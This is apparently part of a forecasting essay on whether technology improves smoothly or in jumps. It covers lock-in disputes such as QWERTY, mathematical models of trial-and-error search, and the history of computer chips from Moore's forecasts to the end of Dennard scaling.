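The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that harmful lock-in is rare. According to Puffert, they argue that people in Arthur's example are too passive. If B is better in the long run, its owner can sell it below cost to the first adopters and make the money back later. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether markets make errors that someone could have corrected at the time for less than the benefit. They do not count it as a market failure if switching would cost more than it is worth, or if nobody could have known which technology was better.

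Puffert answers that people normally don't know how a new technology will fare. Suppliers will not subsidise B if they too expect A to stay ahead. Arthur's model also assumes that nobody owns either technology, which is true of a railway gauge but not of most products.

Much of this dispute has been about the typewriter keyboard. According to David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the inventor Christopher Sholes was trying to stop his machine's typebars from jamming when he arrived by trial and error at something close to the QWERTY layout. Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 of them in the United States, and rival typewriters with other keyboards soon appeared, some of which had no typebars to jam. But touch typing, introduced late in that decade, was designed for Remington's keyboard. As more typists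 learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn led more typists to learn the layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

David called QWERTY the wrong system, citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy evidence was thin, as only fourteen typists were selected for the 1944 study, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage for Dvorak of 2 to 6 percent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman later put it at about 10 percent.

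They attacked David's evidence that QWERTY is bad more successfully than his account of how it won. Puffert notes that they never addressed the role of independent typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did so at the time that mattered.

In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay concludes that QWERTY won on technical merit rather than by accident. On an 1896 Remington, type bars were most likely to jam when two neighbouring bars were struck in quick succession. Kay searched the text of *A Tale of Two Cities* for pairs of letters whose bars were neighbours. Such a pair comes up about once every 860 words with QWERTY, but on the same machine it would come up once every 14 words with an alphabetical keyboard and once every 27 with Dvorak.

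This convincingly explains why Sholes's keyboard suited his machine, but not why people still use the layout on computers, which have no typebars. The natural reading is that engineers solved a real problem well and people kept using the layout after the problem was gone.

The keyboard is a poor guide to how much harm lock-in can do, because only a few percent of typing speed is at stake. Puffert's strongest example is the small coal wagon, which British railways kept using until after the Second World War. One historian estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and many of these belonged to the collieries, whose rights the law protected. The old wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both industries. If a technology's costs fall by 10 percent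 a year, a saving of 56 percent equals nearly eight years of progress, just short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

### Engineers have aims

Unlike genetic mutation, engineering is purposeful. Engineers can also combine several inventions in a single product and borrow from unrelated technologies, as aircraft builders did with the petrol engine from cars, whereas a bird cannot acquire a useful trait from a beetle. A further difficulty, raised in *The structure of invention* (2007), is that there may be no universal pattern of invention, because inventions come about in such different ways, some through one person working alone and others through several groups.

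If variation is guided, large steps should be more common in technology than in biology. In nature, every intermediate form must survive and reproduce, so a species cannot easily pass through a worse design on the way to a better one. A company, however, can fund a design that loses money for ten years because its engineers expect it to succeed eventually. An industry can also borrow all at once what another industry took decades to develop. Natural selection is therefore a poor basis for arguing that AI must improve in small steps, because the analogy between biology and technology fails on this point.

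Good theory lets engineers discard more bad ideas before building anything, but they still need trial and error. As long as they cannot fully predict how a design will perform, some designs will fail, and progress will depend on how many they can test and how well. This was Campbell's original point, and it does not require the variants to be random.

Lock-in can also occur when people act deliberately. Arthur's adopters are rational and know each technology's current payoff exactly, but they don't know its later payoffs. Firms with deliberate strategies were in a similar position in the contest between the VHS and Betamax video recorders. JVC shared VHS with other manufacturers and chose a longer playing time, while Sony went ahead with Betamax without major partners, and its early cassettes could not hold a full American football game. Puffert argues that these decisions gave VHS a lead,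 which grew because distributors and manufacturers wanted to back the likely winner. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that VHS won because customers preferred the longer tape. On either account, people's intentions affected the result, but a strategy that made sense to Sony still failed.

### Shape without rates

These models suggest that progress will look uneven up close. Within a paradigm, engineers make steady improvements that become harder to find as they use up the easy ones. A breakthrough then leads to faster progress, many failures and a contest between designs. During this period, the best machine and the machine most people use may follow different curves, since the winning design was behind the frontier in the industries Anderson and Tushman studied. A forecaster who plots record performance will see the change earlier than one who plots typical products.

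This cycle is consistent with very different long-run curves. Suppose each breakthrough triples performance, and the dominant design then improves by 3 percent a year until the next breakthrough. If breakthroughs come every ten years, performance grows by an average of 15 percent a year. If they come every thirty years, the average is just under 7 percent. In either case, a forecaster with data only from a period between breakthroughs would see 3 percent growth.

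The theory explains little about that interval. Devezas quotes the botanist Hugo de Vries, who wrote in 1904 that natural selection "can not explain the arrival of the fittest", and the same gap exists for technology. Nelson and Winter, Dosi, and Anderson and Tushman explain what happens to new designs much better than when the next important one will appear. Devezas also observed in 2005 that most of the literature was verbal theory, with very little simulation.

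In 2008, Nelson offered a partial explanation of why some fields advance faster than others. Progress tends to be faster where engineers can control and replicate what they are working on, and where the underlying science is strong. This might help a forecaster rank technologies, but estimating the rate of progress requires a mathematical model of the search process.

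## Can trial and error produce a smooth exponential?

In the simplest mathematical model of search, engineers try new methods at random and keep the cheapest one so far. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) uses random search to explain why manufacturing costs follow Wright's law. In Muth's theory, factory staff do the searching and come across better techniques as they gain experience.

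### The best of many draws

Let every method cost somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After n trials, the n costs divide the interval into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length. The cheapest method sits at the end of the first gap, so its expected cost is

1 / (n + 1)

Once n is large, doubling the number of trials halves the cost. This is Wright's law with an exponent of 1 and trials in place of cumulative production.

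Improvements become rarer as the search goes on. Each of the first n trials is equally likely to be the cheapest, so the nth trial sets a new record with probability 1/n. The expected number of improvements, counting the first trial, is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is close to ln n + 0.58 when n is large.

| Trials | Expected best cost | Expected improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 2.9 |
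| 100 | 0.0099 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 7.5 |

A laboratory that runs 100 trials a year can expect about five improvements in its first year, two or three in the next nine years, and two or three in the ninety years after that. If the total number of trials doubles every year instead, improvements arrive at a steady rate of about seven a decade and the cost halves every year. Random search can therefore produce a steady exponential, but in this model only while search effort also grows exponentially. Sahal used the same algebra to link Wright's law and Moore's law.

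McNerney, Farmer and colleagues explain Muth's result by two opposing effects in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009). Each success halves the cost on average, but a cost half as high takes twice as many trials to beat.

There must also be a cheaper method left to find. Muth assumed a fixed population of possibilities, so in his theory cost reductions can eventually stop. If the cheapest possible method costs 0.05, more trials will bring the cost closer to 0.05 but never below it, however fast the search grows.

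Steady progress is possible without growing effort if the range of possibilities improves. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, Evenson and Kislev (1976) model applied research as a search through a given range of possibilities, which basic research shifts. If effort in both stays constant, technology eventually improves at the same rate as basic knowledge. Extra applied research narrows the gap between the technology in use and what basic knowledge allows, but it does not raise the long-run rate. If a government doubles its applied research budget every few years, those doublings sustain the smooth trend in Muth's model, whereas in Evenson and Kislev's the trend would have continued without them.

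Muth's model fits the shape of cost records better than it fits the errors in cost forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that these errors accumulate, as they would if a lucky year permanently shifted the path of costs. In Muth's model, a lucky find is hard to beat, so the next improvement usually takes a long time and the cost drifts back towards its expected path. Something else must be adding to the errors in real data, perhaps unpredictable changes in search effort or in the range of possible methods.

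### Parts that depend on one another

Most technologies have many parts, and changing one often forces changes to others. Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues modelled this in *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (2000), and their simulations matched real cost curves for suitable parameter values. McNerney and colleagues simplified the model enough to solve it mathematically.

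In their version, a technology consists of components, and its total cost is the sum of their costs. A component can be a physical part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Each attempt at innovation has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. List the components that a change to it would affect. There are d of them, including the component itself.
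3. Draw a new random cost for each component on the list.
4. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise discard them all.

After many attempts, the total cost follows a power law:

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here t is the number of attempts, and γ measures how scarce cheap versions of a component are. The share of versions that cost less than a small amount c is proportional to c^γ. In Muth's example, γ is 1.

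Links between components slow progress because a change has to lower the combined cost of all the components it affects. Suppose γ = 1 and each component costs 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A component with no links improves in one attempt out of 10. If a change affects three components, their new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 222 attempts. When each component's cost has fallen to 0.05, the chance of improvement halves to 1 in 20 without links, but falls by a factor of eight, to about 1 in 1,800, with three linked components.

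Even so, both designs improve exponentially if search effort grows exponentially. The table assumes that γ is 1 and that the total number of attempts grows by 30 percent a year.

| Components affected by each change | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 23% |
| 3 | 21% | 8% |
| 10 | 7% | 3% |

Design complexity could therefore explain why some technologies improve much faster than others. The total number of components does not affect the long-run exponent, so a machine with thousands of loosely connected parts could improve faster than one with a few parts that all depend on one another.

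McNerney and colleagues proposed testing this with the charts engineers already draw of which parts of a product affect which others. Researchers could check whether costs have fallen more slowly for products with more links. But nobody can easily measure γ separately. Wind turbines have a Wright exponent of only 0.07, which could mean that their parts are tightly linked or that better parts are scarce. Nobody counts attempts either, so researchers have to use production, research spending or time as a proxy.

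The model also leaves out much of what engineers do. Its innovators draw at random without learning from earlier attempts, and the links between parts never change, although engineers often improve products by redesigning those links. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, add that neither this model nor its predecessors include the exchange between science and technology. They include it in their own model to try to explain why performance usually rises exponentially but at very different rates.

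### One bottleneck or many

In real designs some parts have many more links than others. A part can then improve in more than one way, because engineers may change it directly or change some other part that affects it. Its long-run pace depends on the easiest of these routes, the one that disturbs the fewest components. The pace of the whole technology depends on the part whose easiest route is hardest. McNerney and colleagues define design complexity accordingly:

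d* = max over parts i of (min over parts j that affect i of dⱼ)

where dⱼ is the number of components that a change to part j disturbs. The parts that share the maximum value are the bottlenecks, and d* replaces d in the formula for the exponent.

Whether progress looks steady depends on the number of bottlenecks. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components, running each design 50,000 times. In one design, four components tied as the slowest to improve, and the total cost fell fairly smoothly because good and bad luck among the four partly cancelled out. In another, one component improved far more slowly than the rest and came to make up most of the cost as the others got cheaper. The total cost then barely moved for long periods and dropped sharply whenever an attempt to improve that component succeeded.

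The saving from improving one part depends on that part's share of the total cost. If a machine costs 100 dollars and has ten parts at 10 dollars each, halving the cost of one part saves 5 percent. If one part costs 91 dollars and the other nine cost a dollar each, halving the cost of the expensive part saves over 45 percent, while halving the cost of any other part saves half a percent.

Both simulations used the same rules of trial and error, so an evolutionary account of a technology does not by itself imply an uneven path. A forecaster needs to know how the cost divides among the parts. That breakdown can also give some warning of a breakthrough, because the bottleneck's share of the cost rises during the quiet period, but it does not show when the breakthrough will come.

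### Adding up S-curves

So far the engineers have been improving a single design. When it approaches its limit, the trend can continue only if a new design takes over. Particle accelerators are a well-known case. From 1930 onwards, each type of accelerator reached higher energies until it hit a ceiling and another type replaced it. According to *Big and Small* (2010), the curve that joins these histories is exponential, with energy rising by a factor of 10¹⁰ in 60 years, or tenfold every six years.

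To see how this works, add up a series of logistic curves:

P(t) = Σ Lᵢ / (1 + e^(−k(t − tᵢ)))

Suppose each technology has a ceiling Lᵢ four times as high as the last and an inflection point tᵢ ten years later, with k set at 0.5. Each technology's term in the sum is then four times what the previous technology's term was ten years earlier, so the total quadruples each decade, or grows by about 15 percent a year. Within each decade, the total stays within about 6 percent of an exact exponential. A record that follows only the best technology at any time is rougher, but it still stays within 30 percent of an exponential. Ordinary measurement error in annual data could easily obscure the switches from one technology to the next.

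If the next technology arrives ten years late, the total grows by only 1.5 percent a year between years 5 and 10, counting from the current technology's inflection point, instead of about 17 percent. If all the later technologies are also ten years late, normal growth then resumes but the total remains at a quarter of its old trend. If only one is late and its successor arrives on schedule, the total rises eightfold between years 10 and 20 and makes up most of the shortfall. A forecaster in year 10 would see the same stall in either case.

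The exponential in this example comes entirely from assuming that new technologies arrive at regular intervals and that each multiplies the ceiling by the same factor. If every technology had the same ceiling, each would add the same amount and the total would grow roughly in a straight line. Kurzweil's argument that successive S-curves add up to exponential growth therefore needs a separate reason to expect regular arrivals. New technologies might arrive regularly because search effort grows, or because engineers tend to look for alternatives once a design stalls, but neither guarantees that an alternative will be ready in time.

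### Searches that get stuck

A search can also stall well short of any physical limit. For example, the seed sorter might score 6 for overall performance with a slow belt and a simple camera. A faster belt alone would blur the pictures and lower the score to 3, and a better camera alone would add expense for little benefit and lower it to 5. Both changes together would raise the score to 9, but engineers who make one change at a time and keep only improvements will never reach that design. They are on a local peak, a design that is better than all its immediate neighbours but not the best available.

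The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows how often this happens. A design has N parts, each with two possible versions. Each part contributes a random value between 0 and 1, which depends on its own version and the versions of K other parts.

When K is 0, the parts are independent and there is only one peak. *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) puts the typical climb to it at N/2 steps, or ten for a design with 20 parts. At the other extreme, every part depends on every other, and a single change gives the design an entirely new random score. A design is then a local peak if it beats its N neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). Since there are 2^N designs, the average number of peaks is

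2^N / (N + 1)

as *Percolation and lack of self-averaging in a frustrated evolutionary model* proves. With 20 parts, that makes about 50,000 peaks among a million designs. The climbs are also short. Each improvement roughly halves the number of designs that are better still, so the length of a climb grows only with the logarithm of N, according to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*.

These peaks are also not very high. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, found that for a wide class of systems the peaks within reach get closer to average quality as complexity increases. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, by contrast, complexity slows the search but never stops it, because engineers can always draw a new version of a component instead of having to choose from a fixed list, as they must in Kauffman's model.

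Firms in many industries keep improving their products, which is evidence against permanent stalling. *Adder* (Korhonen and Kasmire, 2012), a paper on computer models of technology, points out that the NK model doesn't allow the components themselves to improve. Its searchers also usually look only one move ahead. The model is more convincing as an explanation of why a technology might pause than as a prediction that it will stop improving.

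A firm can escape a local peak by changing many parts of its technology at once. Lobo and Macready (1999), in *Landscapes*, calculate that a firm with a poor or average technology should search far from its current design, then search nearby once it has found a good one. A very distant design is nearly an independent draw, so Muth's arithmetic applies, and each success makes the next one harder to find. The likely result is a long plateau, then a jump to a better region and a quick series of small improvements there.

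### Waiting for a missing piece

New technologies often combine older ones. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) gives the example of radio. Engineers built an amplifier circuit from the triode vacuum tube in 1912, the amplifier made the oscillator possible, and these and other components led to radio broadcasting.

Arthur and Polak simulated such a process with logic circuits. Their program usually started with one component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step the program wired together up to a dozen existing circuits at random and compared the results with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. If a new circuit came closer to one of these functions than any existing circuit, or did the same job with fewer components, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

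The program eventually produced a circuit that correctly adds two eight-bit numbers. Random guessing could not have found this circuit directly, since there are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs. The program succeeded by first finding simpler circuits that were useful in themselves. One of these was the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried digit. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the list of goals, the program failed to find even a two-bit adder in a million steps.

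Progress was slow at first and then came in clusters. Once the program had a circuit for the logical function OR, it soon found versions with three, four and five inputs. A better circuit could also make others obsolete, along with any components used only in those circuits. Most of these waves of obsolescence were small and a few were large. Their sizes roughly followed a power law, although the simulation was too small to show a wide range.

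The choice of goals also affected the speed. With a short list of functions chosen for building adders, the program found an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With the general list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a four-bit one. Real engineers choose their goals and do not wire parts together at random, so the step counts cannot be used to estimate calendar time. But a directed search needs stepping stones too. A research programme may make no progress for years because one component is missing, then advance quickly when somebody develops it for another purpose.

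*A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2002) represents technologies as squares on a grid. Some squares are impossible, and firms search at random near the best technologies they already have. As Korhonen and Kasmire explain, a discovery becomes usable only when an unbroken path of other discoveries connects it to the baseline. If a single missing square separates five discoveries from that path, finding it makes six technologies usable at once.

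The simulated innovations were extremely unequal in size. When the proportion of possible squares was close to the critical value at which long connected paths first appear, the sizes seemed to follow a Pareto distribution with infinite variance. With a tail exponent of 1.5, for example, one innovation in a thousand in such a distribution is at least a hundred times as large as the smallest. With more possible squares, the sizes looked lognormal, still very unequal but less extreme. Searching over a wider area made deadlock less likely and raised the average rate of innovation until it levelled off.

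Silverberg and Verspagen built the model to reflect the historical record, in which innovations cluster more than they would by chance and the rate at which they arrive has grown almost exponentially for several centuries. The overall trend can therefore be smooth even when individual innovations arrive unevenly.

### When to expect smooth progress, and when to expect jumps

Evolutionary models predict smooth progress when a technology has many independent components of similar importance. In Muth's model, the typical random deviation in the cost of one component is about as large as the cost. For a product with 100 equally expensive and independent components, the typical deviation in total cost is only about 10 percent. If one of those components makes up 90 percent of the cost, the deviation rises to about 90 percent.

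Search effort must also keep growing, unless basic research keeps improving the range of possibilities. A sudden increase in effort makes progress faster but does not necessarily cause a jump. Suppose the total number of trials has been growing by 30 percent a year, and the yearly number suddenly rises tenfold and then continues to grow at the old rate. Trials that would have taken nearly nine years would now take about two and a half. The cost curve would bend sharply downwards without a break, because the cumulative number of trials would still rise continuously. This would be true whether the extra effort came from AI or any other source.

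Trends also look smoother in aggregate measures, such as total computing output or the average cost of electricity, which combine many designs, so one firm's breakthrough moves them only slightly. A measure of the best machine, or of success at one task, averages over less. In Arthur and Polak's simulation, improvements to existing circuits kept accumulating while the circuits that met a goal exactly arrived in bursts. Averaging also smooths a trend poorly if innovations are as unequal as in the roughest version of the percolation model, because a single one can outweigh hundreds of others.

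Jumps are more likely when one bottleneck accounts for most of the cost or limits performance, when several parts have to change together before any of them is useful, or when many finished components can't be used until a single missing one is developed. They are also more likely when a replacement has been improving unnoticed in another field and already performs well above the old design's limit when it is introduced. Records of past performance don't reliably show any of these conditions, so a forecaster has to look for them in the technology itself.

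## How did computer chips stay on trend for decades?

Computer chips have the best-known record of smooth progress in technology, and the abandoned designs behind it are unusually well documented. A chip is a small piece of semiconductor, almost always silicon, that carries many electronic components. Most are transistors, which act as tiny switches. The usual measure of progress is the number of components on one chip.

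### Moore's forecasts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year. He extended the trend for another ten years and forecast 65,000 components on a chip in 1975.

Moore's argument was about the cost per component. Suppose a chip costs one dollar to make and package. If it has 20 components and 95 percent of chips work, each working component costs about 5 cents. With 50 components and 80 percent of chips working, the cost falls to 2.5 cents. With 100 components, defects leave only 30 percent of chips working, and the cost rises to 3.3 cents. The cost per component is lowest at a size somewhere in between, and that size grows as factories learn to avoid defects. Moore put it at 50 components in 1965.

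The early trend was less regular than Moore's famous chart suggests. A 1975 memory chip fell almost exactly on Moore's projected line, but an article from the Electrochemical Society points out that it used a technology well outside the mainstream. The article puts the industry's actual pace over the decade at a doubling every 17 months, or about 130-fold growth, compared with the thousandfold growth Moore forecast. Mollick (2006) adds that Moore's later chart shows no chips between 1965 and 1968. Moore plotted only chips close to the limit of what factories could make, and no product in those years came close.

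Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its sources.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Increase in components per chip |
|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20-fold |
| Finer lines | about 32-fold |
| Cleverer circuits and layouts | about 100-fold |
| All together | about 65,000-fold |

The third source was nearly used up, because the newest memory design, the charge-coupled device (CCD), left almost no empty space on the chip. Moore therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by 1980.

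The slowdown came immediately. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) explains that Intel, which Moore had co-founded, had larger CCD memories almost ready in 1975, and he had expected them to maintain the old pace for a while. Then engineers discovered that stray particles from the packaging were corrupting stored data. CCDs were especially sensitive to these particles, so Intel never sold the new memories.

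Breaking the trend into its sources had revealed a slowdown that the trend line alone did not show. Extending annual doubling from 1975 to 1995 would have predicted another millionfold increase, but the actual increase was a few thousandfold. However, Moore's inside knowledge of the next products made his forecast worse. He concedes that he would have done better to extend the trends in chip size and line width and ignore what he knew about CCDs.

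The two-year doubling has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, had 80 billion in 2022, which is about 25 doublings in 51 years. However, the H100 has nearly 70 times the area of Intel's chip, which accounts for six of those doublings. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years.

### What engineers replaced

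The first transistors, in 1947, used germanium. According to the National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997), silicon has been the principal material since 1957. Silicon works at higher temperatures than germanium and readily grows a layer of its own oxide, an excellent insulator.

The planar process used that oxide as a protective layer over flat transistors, so a factory could make many side by side and connect them with metal strips on top. Jean Hoerni had the idea in Fairchild's early days, but Moore recalls that nobody tried it for a couple of years. The process needed four precisely aligned masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and Fairchild's camera could handle only three. This is a small real example of a finished idea that couldn't be used until a missing piece was available.

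Early chips used bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. Metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistors are controlled by a voltage and take up less room. At least 11 families of logic circuit were in use during the 1970s, but according to Mollick, one after another turned out to have a flaw that ruled it out beyond a certain complexity. Nearly all important products came to use MOS, and later CMOS, a version that pairs two opposite types of MOS transistor and draws little power except when switching. This looks much like Anderson and Tushman's era of ferment followed by a dominant design, yet it barely shows in the component count.

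### Bubble memory

Bell Labs began developing magnetic bubble memory in the late 1960s. It stored each bit as a tiny magnetised spot in a thin film, and a rotating magnetic field pushed the spots along tracks to a reader. Because it had no moving parts and kept its data without power, many engineers hoped it would replace both memory chips and disks. The Computer History Museum's *Innovative Ideas & Stepping Stones Part I* reports that nearly every major electronics firm was interested by the mid-1970s and that research spending was an estimated 1 billion dollars. Bernhard (1980), in *Computers*, found bubbles competitive with floppy disks in small systems and expected them to compete with disks in larger systems over the next decade.

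Several large firms closed their bubble operations the following year, although the technology was still improving fast. The largest commercial bubble chips went from 92 kilobits in 1977 to 4 megabits in 1983, a doubling about every 13 months. But memory chips were much faster, and hard disks kept getting cheaper. A forecaster in 1979 could have extended the trend in bubble capacity quite accurately and still been wrong about whether anyone would buy the product.

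CCDs also failed as memory, but they are sensitive to light and went on to become the image sensors in digital cameras.

### A superconducting computer

Superconductors carry current without resistance when they are very cold. IBM's first attempt to build a computer from them used a switch called the cryotron. Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen write in *Superconductivity at IBM* (2012) that about 100 people were working on it by the end of 1956, and that IBM gave up in 1965 because it could not make the circuits reliably.

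The second attempt used Josephson junctions, each made of two superconductors separated by an extremely thin insulator. A junction could switch in less than a billionth of a second and needed very little power. The project grew from one researcher with the cryotron group's leftover equipment to about 125 people and 20 million dollars a year in the early 1980s (Mody, 2016, *Between research and development*). The US National Security Agency, which wanted a machine fast enough to break Soviet codes, paid about a quarter of this. The whole programme cost around 250 million dollars in 2016 money.

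In 1980 an IBM committee estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a bipolar silicon chip using the same power. Twelve of the fifteen members of a follow-up task force voted to cancel the project, but IBM appointed a new manager and gave it two more years. By then the prospects were worse. Some switches failed to reset after each step, and fixing this would have reduced speed. The memory cells also looked hard to shrink. IBM cancelled the project in September 1983, and a Japanese government programme reached the same conclusion in 1989.

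If silicon's speed doubles every two years, silicon overcomes a competitor's threefold advantage in just over three years. IBM itself abandoned bipolar chips for MOS in the early 1990s, so both of the technologies that the committee had compared in 1980 lost.

### Gallium arsenide

Moore had written in 1965 that silicon would remain the basic material and that gallium arsenide, another semiconductor, would be important for microwave circuits. Others later expected much more of gallium arsenide. Electrons move through it about six times faster than through silicon, and *New Super‐fast Semi‐conductor Material for Future Electronic Systems* (1984) suggested that it could well replace the silicon chip in aircraft radar and communications. An article in Air Force Magazine (1989) still said that, in theory, gallium arsenide and related compounds should take over in high-performance computing.

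No single figure exists for the cost of developing gallium arsenide chips. The American defence research agency DARPA funded work on the material from the mid-1970s. The Los Angeles Times' *McDonnell Douglas Astronautics Develops High-Speed Memory Chip* describes a $14.5 million Pentagon contract under which the company produced a processor that it called faster than any existing 32-bit chip. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray used gallium arsenide in the Cray-3, which cost $30 million. According to the Computer History Museum's *Cray-3 CPU section*, the chips were difficult to manufacture, and Cray had to invest in the company making them. His firm delivered one machine and went bankrupt in 1995.

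This is the most plausible case of lock-in among the four. The US government's Advanced Technology Program, which gave a gallium arsenide company 2 million dollars in the 1990s, noted that silicon had received years of refinement in design and manufacturing that gallium arsenide had not. But silicon also had advantages that no subsidy could have removed. Gallium arsenide has no oxide comparable to silicon's, and its crystals are brittle and expensive. Equal investment would surely have narrowed the gap, but nobody can show that it would have been enough to close it.

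Moore's guess about microwaves was right. Gallium arsenide amplifies radio signals very well, and the Defense Media Network notes that every smartphone contains a small piece of it for that purpose.

### X-rays and extreme ultraviolet

Lithography prints the circuit pattern by shining light through a mask onto a coated slice of silicon. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines, so in 1975 Moore looked to X-rays and electron beams for the next improvements. Mollick recounts that the industry expected optical lithography to reach its limit by the mid-1980s, and that some firms developed expensive alternatives. IBM installed a particle accelerator at a New York chip plant to produce X-rays.

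X-rays were hard to use because no practical lens could focus them. An optical machine shrinks the pattern to a quarter or a fifth of its size on the way to the chip, which also shrinks any flaws in the mask. An X-ray mask had to carry the pattern at its final size, on a membrane thin enough for the rays to pass through. Engineers also kept improving ordinary optics. In 1995 Moore admitted that he and others had wrongly predicted the end of optical lithography at one micrometre, and then doubted that it could print lines finer than 0.18. It eventually printed lines several times finer than that. These experts underestimated how far the technology could improve, as did the S-curve fits that Wagenvoort examined.

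Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) was the eventual successor. It uses light with a wavelength of about 13 nanometres, which Moore, in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, calls "really soft x-ray". Glass absorbs this light, so the machine has to use mirrors, each of which reflects only about 70 percent of it. After ten mirrors, less than 3 percent is left. Developing a bright enough source took far longer than planned. Intel helped organise a research consortium in 1997, and the industry hoped to use EUV by the mid-2000s, but volume production began only around 2018 and 2019.

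Transistor counts kept rising even though EUV arrived more than ten years late, whereas a ten-year delay caused a stall in the earlier S-curve example. Chip makers kept improving their chips by putting water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, and by printing the densest layers in several separate exposures. This was slow and costly, and it worked better for some companies than for others. Intel's 10-nanometre generation arrived about three years late, but a chart of the industry's best chips doesn't show the delay because Intel's Taiwanese competitor TSMC kept advancing.

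### Why the total stayed smooth

None of these dead ends interrupted the trend, because engineers were pursuing each one as an alternative to a silicon process that was still improving. If bubble memory had been the only way to make a larger memory in 1981, its failure would be visible in the trend. The industry could afford to pursue several candidates for most steps. In the 1950s, IBM alone was pursuing at least seven approaches to computer memory.

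Competition between countries had a similar effect. Mollick gives the example of the 64-kilobit memory chip around 1980. American firms tried to build in new techniques they would need for the following generation, and most ran into delays. Japanese firms upgraded their previous design and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick argues that in previous decades the whole generation would have been late.

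From the early 1990s, the Semiconductor Industry Association also published a roadmap of the line widths the industry should reach and when. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, coatings, masks and design software at the same time. The design-complexity model showed that such links between parts slow the search for improvements, but a shared timetable lets separate companies change the parts together. In Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, Moore said the industry could essentially stay on the curve if it stayed on the roadmap.

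A trend is weaker evidence that technology naturally improves at a constant rate when companies are aiming for it. But the roadmap cannot explain the first decades. Components per chip had already been growing exponentially for sixteen years by 1975, and Moore told Mollick that he did not think anybody was planning their business around his forecast from that year.

The effort needed for each step grew enormously. A typical piece of factory equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel opened in 1968, and Moore expected a production tool to cost $12 million by the late 1990s. Vreeker (2015) reports in *Need we say Moore?* that annual research spending at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the leading lithography machines, rose from under €5 million in 1984 to €1.1 billion in 2014.

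In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so the figure includes spending on equipment. They estimate that research effort grew by about 7 percent a year and density by about 35 percent.

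This fits the prediction that steady exponential progress needs exponentially growing effort, but not Muth's simplest model, in which 7 percent more trials each year would cut costs by only about 7 percent a year. Geometry explains part of the difference, because halving the width and spacing of the lines quadruples the number of components that fit. Faster computers probably also helped by letting engineers simulate many more designs for the same money, so the number of variants tried may have grown much faster than the number of researchers.

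Effort cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Moore calculated in 1995 that the chip industry, about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986, would reach 10 percent by 2025 if it kept growing at the same rate. He thought this impossible, and the industry's sales in 2025 were below 1 percent of world output.

### When clock speeds stalled

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster. Moore had remarked in 1965 that shrinking a circuit would let it run at higher speed for the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

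C V² f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of steps per second. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k and lower the voltage to match, C and V both fall by k, and f can rise by k. Each transistor then uses 1/k² as much power, and k² as many fit in the same area. The chip gets faster without getting hotter.

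The rule broke down when the voltage approached one volt. At lower voltages, transistors leaked too much current even when switched off. If the voltage stays fixed as transistors shrink, raising the clock speed by a factor of k leaves the power of each transistor unchanged, so the heat per unit of area rises by a factor of k². In a typical generation, k is about 1.4, so the heat per unit of area doubles. After three generations, a 100-watt chip would become an 800-watt chip of the same size.

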